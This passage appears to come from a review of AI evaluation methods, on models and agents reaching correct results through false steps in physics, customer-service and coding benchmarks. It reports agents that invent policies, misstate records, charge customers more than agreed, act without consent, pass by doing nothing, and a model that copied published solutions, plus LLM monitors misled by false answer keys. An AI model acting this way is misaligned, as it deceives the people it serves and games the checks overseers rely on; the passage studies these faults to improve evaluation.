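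| Model | Text reasoning only (%) | Edits requested, no new picture (%) | Edited picture (%) | Misleading picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

The edited pictures hardly helped. Three of the four models did better with text alone, perhaps because the program often edited the pictures badly. But misleading pictures lowered every model's accuracy further, by an average of about 14 points on problems about three-dimensional scenes, so the models were using the pictures. A researcher who checked only whether the pictures raised accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the models ignored them.

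Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how much each model's later reasoning used the edited picture. For three-dimensional scenes, misleading pictures lowered scores by 3.5 points where GPT-5.4 rated the picture as unused and by 15.5 points where it rated the picture as fully used. The written reasoning was therefore a fair guide to the picture's influence on these problems. On the other kinds of problem, the link was weaker or inconsistent.

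### Physics solutions from 2026 models

Current models still reach correct answers through false steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI systems. Each model solved the questions in numbered steps. For each of the 237 solutions, the researchers recorded whether the answer was correct and which step, if any, first contained a false claim.

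| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) came with a false step. The correlation between having no false steps and answering correctly is 0.81, because every wrong answer also had a false step. Someone who saw only this correlation could easily miss the false steps behind correct answers.

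The 16% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures for mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false just because the model had failed to justify it, so a miracle step could pass if the result it stated was true. They also counted every false claim, even one that had no effect on the answer. Their figure may therefore include harmless slips and leave out some solutions whose steps could not have produced the answer.

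The errors were also hard to agree on. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately labelled all the solutions. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both sets marked a faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing the source of each label, and 16 of the 24 crucial cases depend on his decisions.

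The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. Without corrections, some valid solutions would have counted as failures.

Checking steps by hand takes so much expert time that researchers increasingly leave it to language models. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as monitors, with and without access to the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, access to the correct answer raised the share of errors the models detected by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was correct but a step was false, access lowered the share by 8 points, a change that could be due to chance.

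The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answers. When the monitors were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, they flagged errors 66 points less often. When they were given a sound solution and told that a different, wrong answer was correct, they flagged errors 58 points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they placed the error at a step in the middle of the solution. A monitor that has been given the answer can therefore seem to be checking the reasoning when it is mostly comparing answers. Researchers who use a language model to count false steps should have it judge the solution before they give it the answer key.

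## Agents that reach the required result by faulty steps

An agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as a program that changes a flight booking or edits a file. Benchmarks usually score agents by their results. In τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Its success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the expected state. In SWE-bench, an agent edits the code of a real software project to fix a reported problem, and it succeeds if a set of hidden tests then passes.

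This kind of scoring takes little effort and lets agents reach a good result in different ways. But it leaves out most of what the agent looked up, what it told the customer and how it decided on its changes.

### The right booking and the wrong information

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench dialogue in which a customer wants to move an Atlanta-to-Philadelphia trip to the next day and switch from business class to the cheapest economy seats. The agent, Kimi-K2-Thinking, finds the right flights. It then offers to put the refund on a travel certificate, which the airline's rules don't allow for a changed booking. It also gives the second flight's departure time as 5 p.m., although the record it has just retrieved shows 11 p.m. The customer agrees. When the system rejects the certificate, the agent switches to a gift card without asking the customer.

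The booking now matches the expected one, which has the refund on the gift card, so the agent gets full marks. But the agent was lucky, because it would have failed if the system had accepted the certificate.

### Checking what the agent did and said

Cao and colleagues tested how often agents reach the required result by faulty steps. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They classified each agent's actions as reading records, changing records or sending messages. GPT-5 then judged the full transcripts, partly by making six checks on whether these actions were consistent with the rules, the customer's wishes and each other.

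| Check | Question | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the rules? | Mistral changed a trip's destination, which the rules forbid |
| Policy faithfulness | Did it describe the rules correctly? | Kimi invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | Did its actions match its claims? | GPT-5 did not make a transfer that the customer had confirmed |
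| Data faithfulness | Did it report the records correctly? | Mistral invented a flight and its price |
| Intent adherence | Did it respect the customer's wishes? | Mistral charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69 |
| Question fulfilment | Did it answer every question or explain why not? | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a question |

They combined the checks by gating, which counts a success only if the agent also passes every check:

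gated success = success × *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*₆

Each term is 1 or 0, so a single failed check turns a success into a failure. The table gives the results as percentages. "All four trials" is the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded every time.

| Domain and model | Success | Gated success | Successes with a violation | All four trials | All four trials, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
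| Retail, Kimi | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Retail, Mistral | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Airline, Mistral | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. Gating changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral went from 7 points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind. The order stayed the same in airline.

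The drop to between 2% and 24% for all four trials looks even worse, partly because an agent has to succeed every time. If an agent's four trials were independent, a fall in its success rate from 79% to 58% would cut its chance of succeeding in all four from 39% to 11%.

Computing these figures requires both scores for each run, not just the averages. But Cao and colleagues report the gated results only for successful runs. Without the same count for failed runs, we can't tell whether following the procedure made success more likely.

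### Full marks for the wrong reservation

One of these successes closely resembles the dot model's failures to track what the players were talking about. A customer asks Kimi to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opens three of the customer's five reservations, but not the right one. The third one it opens is for a trip from Newark to Orlando, and Kimi finds that the first flight has already landed. It describes this reservation as the Philadelphia–LaGuardia trip and transfers the customer to a human colleague.

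The rules did not allow the cancellation, so the expected result was an unchanged database. The agent had changed nothing and got full marks.

Cao and colleagues describe eight cases in detail, and in five of them the correct result was an unchanged database. An agent can pass such a task by looking up a few records and then doing nothing, much as a program that always answers "no" gets most of the yes-or-no judgements about dots right. The eight cases aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common these tasks are.

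When a task concerns one reservation, researchers could record whether the agent identified it, alongside the final result. They should count tasks that require a change separately, because an agent that chose the wrong reservation is much less likely to pass them.

### Can we trust the violation counts?

The judge was a language model and was also one of the three models being judged, so Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand all 131 airline successes in which it had found a violation. They confirmed a violation in 124 of them. Removing the other seven lowers the share of airline successes with a violation to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral, so false alarms explain little of the result.

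The review also found that each model had a different most common fault. GPT-5's was breaking a rule (35% of its violations), Kimi's was misdescribing a rule (48%), and Mistral's was misreporting data (28%).

But the reviewers looked only at successes that the judge had flagged, so they couldn't find violations it had missed. If GPT-5 judged its own transcripts leniently, GPT-5's true rate could be higher. The reviewers did not check the retail cases this way, although a check of 150 randomly chosen judgements confirmed 89% of them.

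Even the human review was not fully consistent. In one airline task, both GPT-5 and Mistral told the customer they could not add travel insurance after booking. The case notes mark this statement as correct for GPT-5 but as an invented rule for Mistral. Mistral's run contained other violations, so it would have failed the gate anyway.

The benchmark itself causes some violations. In the same GPT-5 run, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change the ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted, but its message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The judge counted this as a broken promise. Making the booking would have lost the agent its full marks, because the benchmark expected an unchanged database. GPT-5 did commit a real fault earlier in the run, when it tried to transfer a customer who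 had refused a transfer.

A faulty answer key can even require an agent to break a rule to pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists τ-bench airline tasks in which the expected action, such as a cancellation, breaks the stated policy. Other rules are ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks without a uniquely correct outcome. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven of these, but left the ambiguous policies as they were.

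Gating also treats small and serious faults alike. Kimi failed a check because it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention that cabin upgrades are an exception. Mistral failed for charging a customer's gift card $140 more than he had agreed to. Each extra check also gives an agent another chance to fail. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Until someone does this, the counts for each kind of violation are more informative than the single gated score.

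### Broken rules and shortcuts

Researchers can find a broken rule by comparing an agent's behaviour with its instructions. To find a shortcut, which concerns how the agent arrived at its result, they usually have to change the case and see whether the result changes as it should.

Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking and requires agents to look up the booking date before cancelling. It has no rule about what they must check before refusing. Each combination is then possible:

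| | Uses the relevant facts | Takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Looks up the date and cancels an eligible booking | Refuses every request unseen, and this one is ineligible |
| Breaks a rule | Looks up the date and cancels, but charges a fee the customer hasn't agreed to | Cancels because the customer says the booking is from this morning |

The agent that refuses every request has broken no rule in this case, but it will wrongly refuse the next eligible customer. The agent that charges the fee cancelled for the right reason but still wronged the customer. A check based on the rules would catch the second agent but miss the first.

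The bottom-right case occurs in practice. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which an agent reached the expected database state without making a lookup the rules required. Their method turns each rule into a short program that checks whether a change is allowed. If the program needs a fact, such as the booking date, the method searches the transcript to see whether the agent had already retrieved it from the database, not just heard it from the customer.

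Six models each attempted a corrected set of 50 airline tasks four times. These near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed data. The method's results matched one author's labels on about 400 runs, but only when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the search code. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote it, most of the detections were false alarms.

The percentages also include failed runs in the denominator, which can hide how often a success was a near-miss. Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest rate, 8%, but it changed data in 144 of its 200 runs and succeeded in only about 78. Its 12 or so near-misses therefore make up about 16% of its successes. The share is the same for GPT-5, although its reported rate is 17%.

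A missing lookup shows that the agent lacked a fact, but not how it would have used that fact. To test this, researchers could change the booking date in the database to last week while the customer still claims to have booked this morning. An agent that uses the record would refuse to cancel, and one that relies on the customer's word would go ahead.

The problem also appears in newer models. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The model got full credit because the benchmark's required result was a cancellation. Across 50 airline tasks, it committed 29 violations.

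### Three requests in one dialogue

Most of these benchmarks give one result per dialogue, but *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gives three, one for each request. Each of its 2,620 dialogues begins with a vague request that the agent has to clarify. For example, a customer asks when "a big game" will take place, and the agent has to find out that they mean a Lakers basketball game in October. Each dialogue then has two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. A language model judges whether the agent fully met each request, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human judgments.

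Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, met 69.6% of the requests but met all three in only 39.8% of dialogues. The latter figure would have been about 34% if its successes were independent, and 65.4%, its success rate on the hardest of the three requests, if they overlapped as much as possible. Success on one request was therefore only weakly associated with success on the others. Some dialogues may be easier, or an early success may help with later requests. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agent a correct first answer and measuring whether it does better on the follow-ups.

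Gholami and colleagues also had the judge rate the quality of each dialogue, including its consistency and efficiency. Across the nine models, average quality and success rate had a rank correlation of 0.23. This matches the dot model's figure only by coincidence, because that figure compares individual dialogues. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality rating and the second-lowest success rate. In one dialogue, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests.

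The three requests are separate tasks rather than steps towards one result, so these scores can't be used to detect a success that followed a failed step. To find such cases, researchers would have to score whether the agent correctly identified the game the customer meant and pair that score with its answer. The judge also receives only the records the agent retrieved for the current request, so it may fail an agent that correctly reuses something from earlier in the conversation. This could explain some of the lower scores on follow-ups.

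### Software fixes that pass the tests

In software, even a wrong result can pass, because tests check only some of what a program does. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,854 different fixes that passed every test, all written by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. One fix ignored a setting that users can pass to the function it was meant to repair.

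Two language models judged each fix. Zhang and colleagues counted it as wrong only if both models rejected it and a short program confirmed the fault. This program had to give the same output with the original code and the developers' own fix, but a different output with the model's fix, which would show that the model had broken something that used to work. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing fixes were wrong. Another 37.3% remained undetermined, partly because a fix that breaks nothing but solves only part of the problem doesn't meet the rule for being wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the fixes counted as wrong, one agreed with 12 and the other with 10.

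Tests can also reject correct fixes, for example by requiring exact wording that the task never mentions. Zhang and colleagues found such a test in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they audited. Comparing each fix's test result with a separate judgment of its correctness reveals both incorrect fixes that pass and correct fixes that fail, which a pass rate alone cannot distinguish.

Stronger agents have the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality. About 20% of the previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

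Software maintainers judge a change by more than whether it passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness, which was needed because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of their objections concerned style, so a rejected change isn't necessarily incorrect. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

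An agent can also work badly and still produce a correct fix. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 successful runs with other successful runs on the same tasks. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent, for example, repeated failed attempts or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Runs score higher the more they resemble other successful runs, so the score may penalise an unusual but sensible approach. It also doesn't test whether the final fix is correct. An agent that finds the right fix on its fifth try has wasted effort, but it may not have broken any rule or taken a shortcut.

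*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of an earlier benchmark, reports that one leading model had copied the published solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to the source, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Its success on the other third seems to have depended on copying, though some of the difference could be chance variation between runs. Better tests would not have exposed the copying, because the copied fixes were the developers' own.
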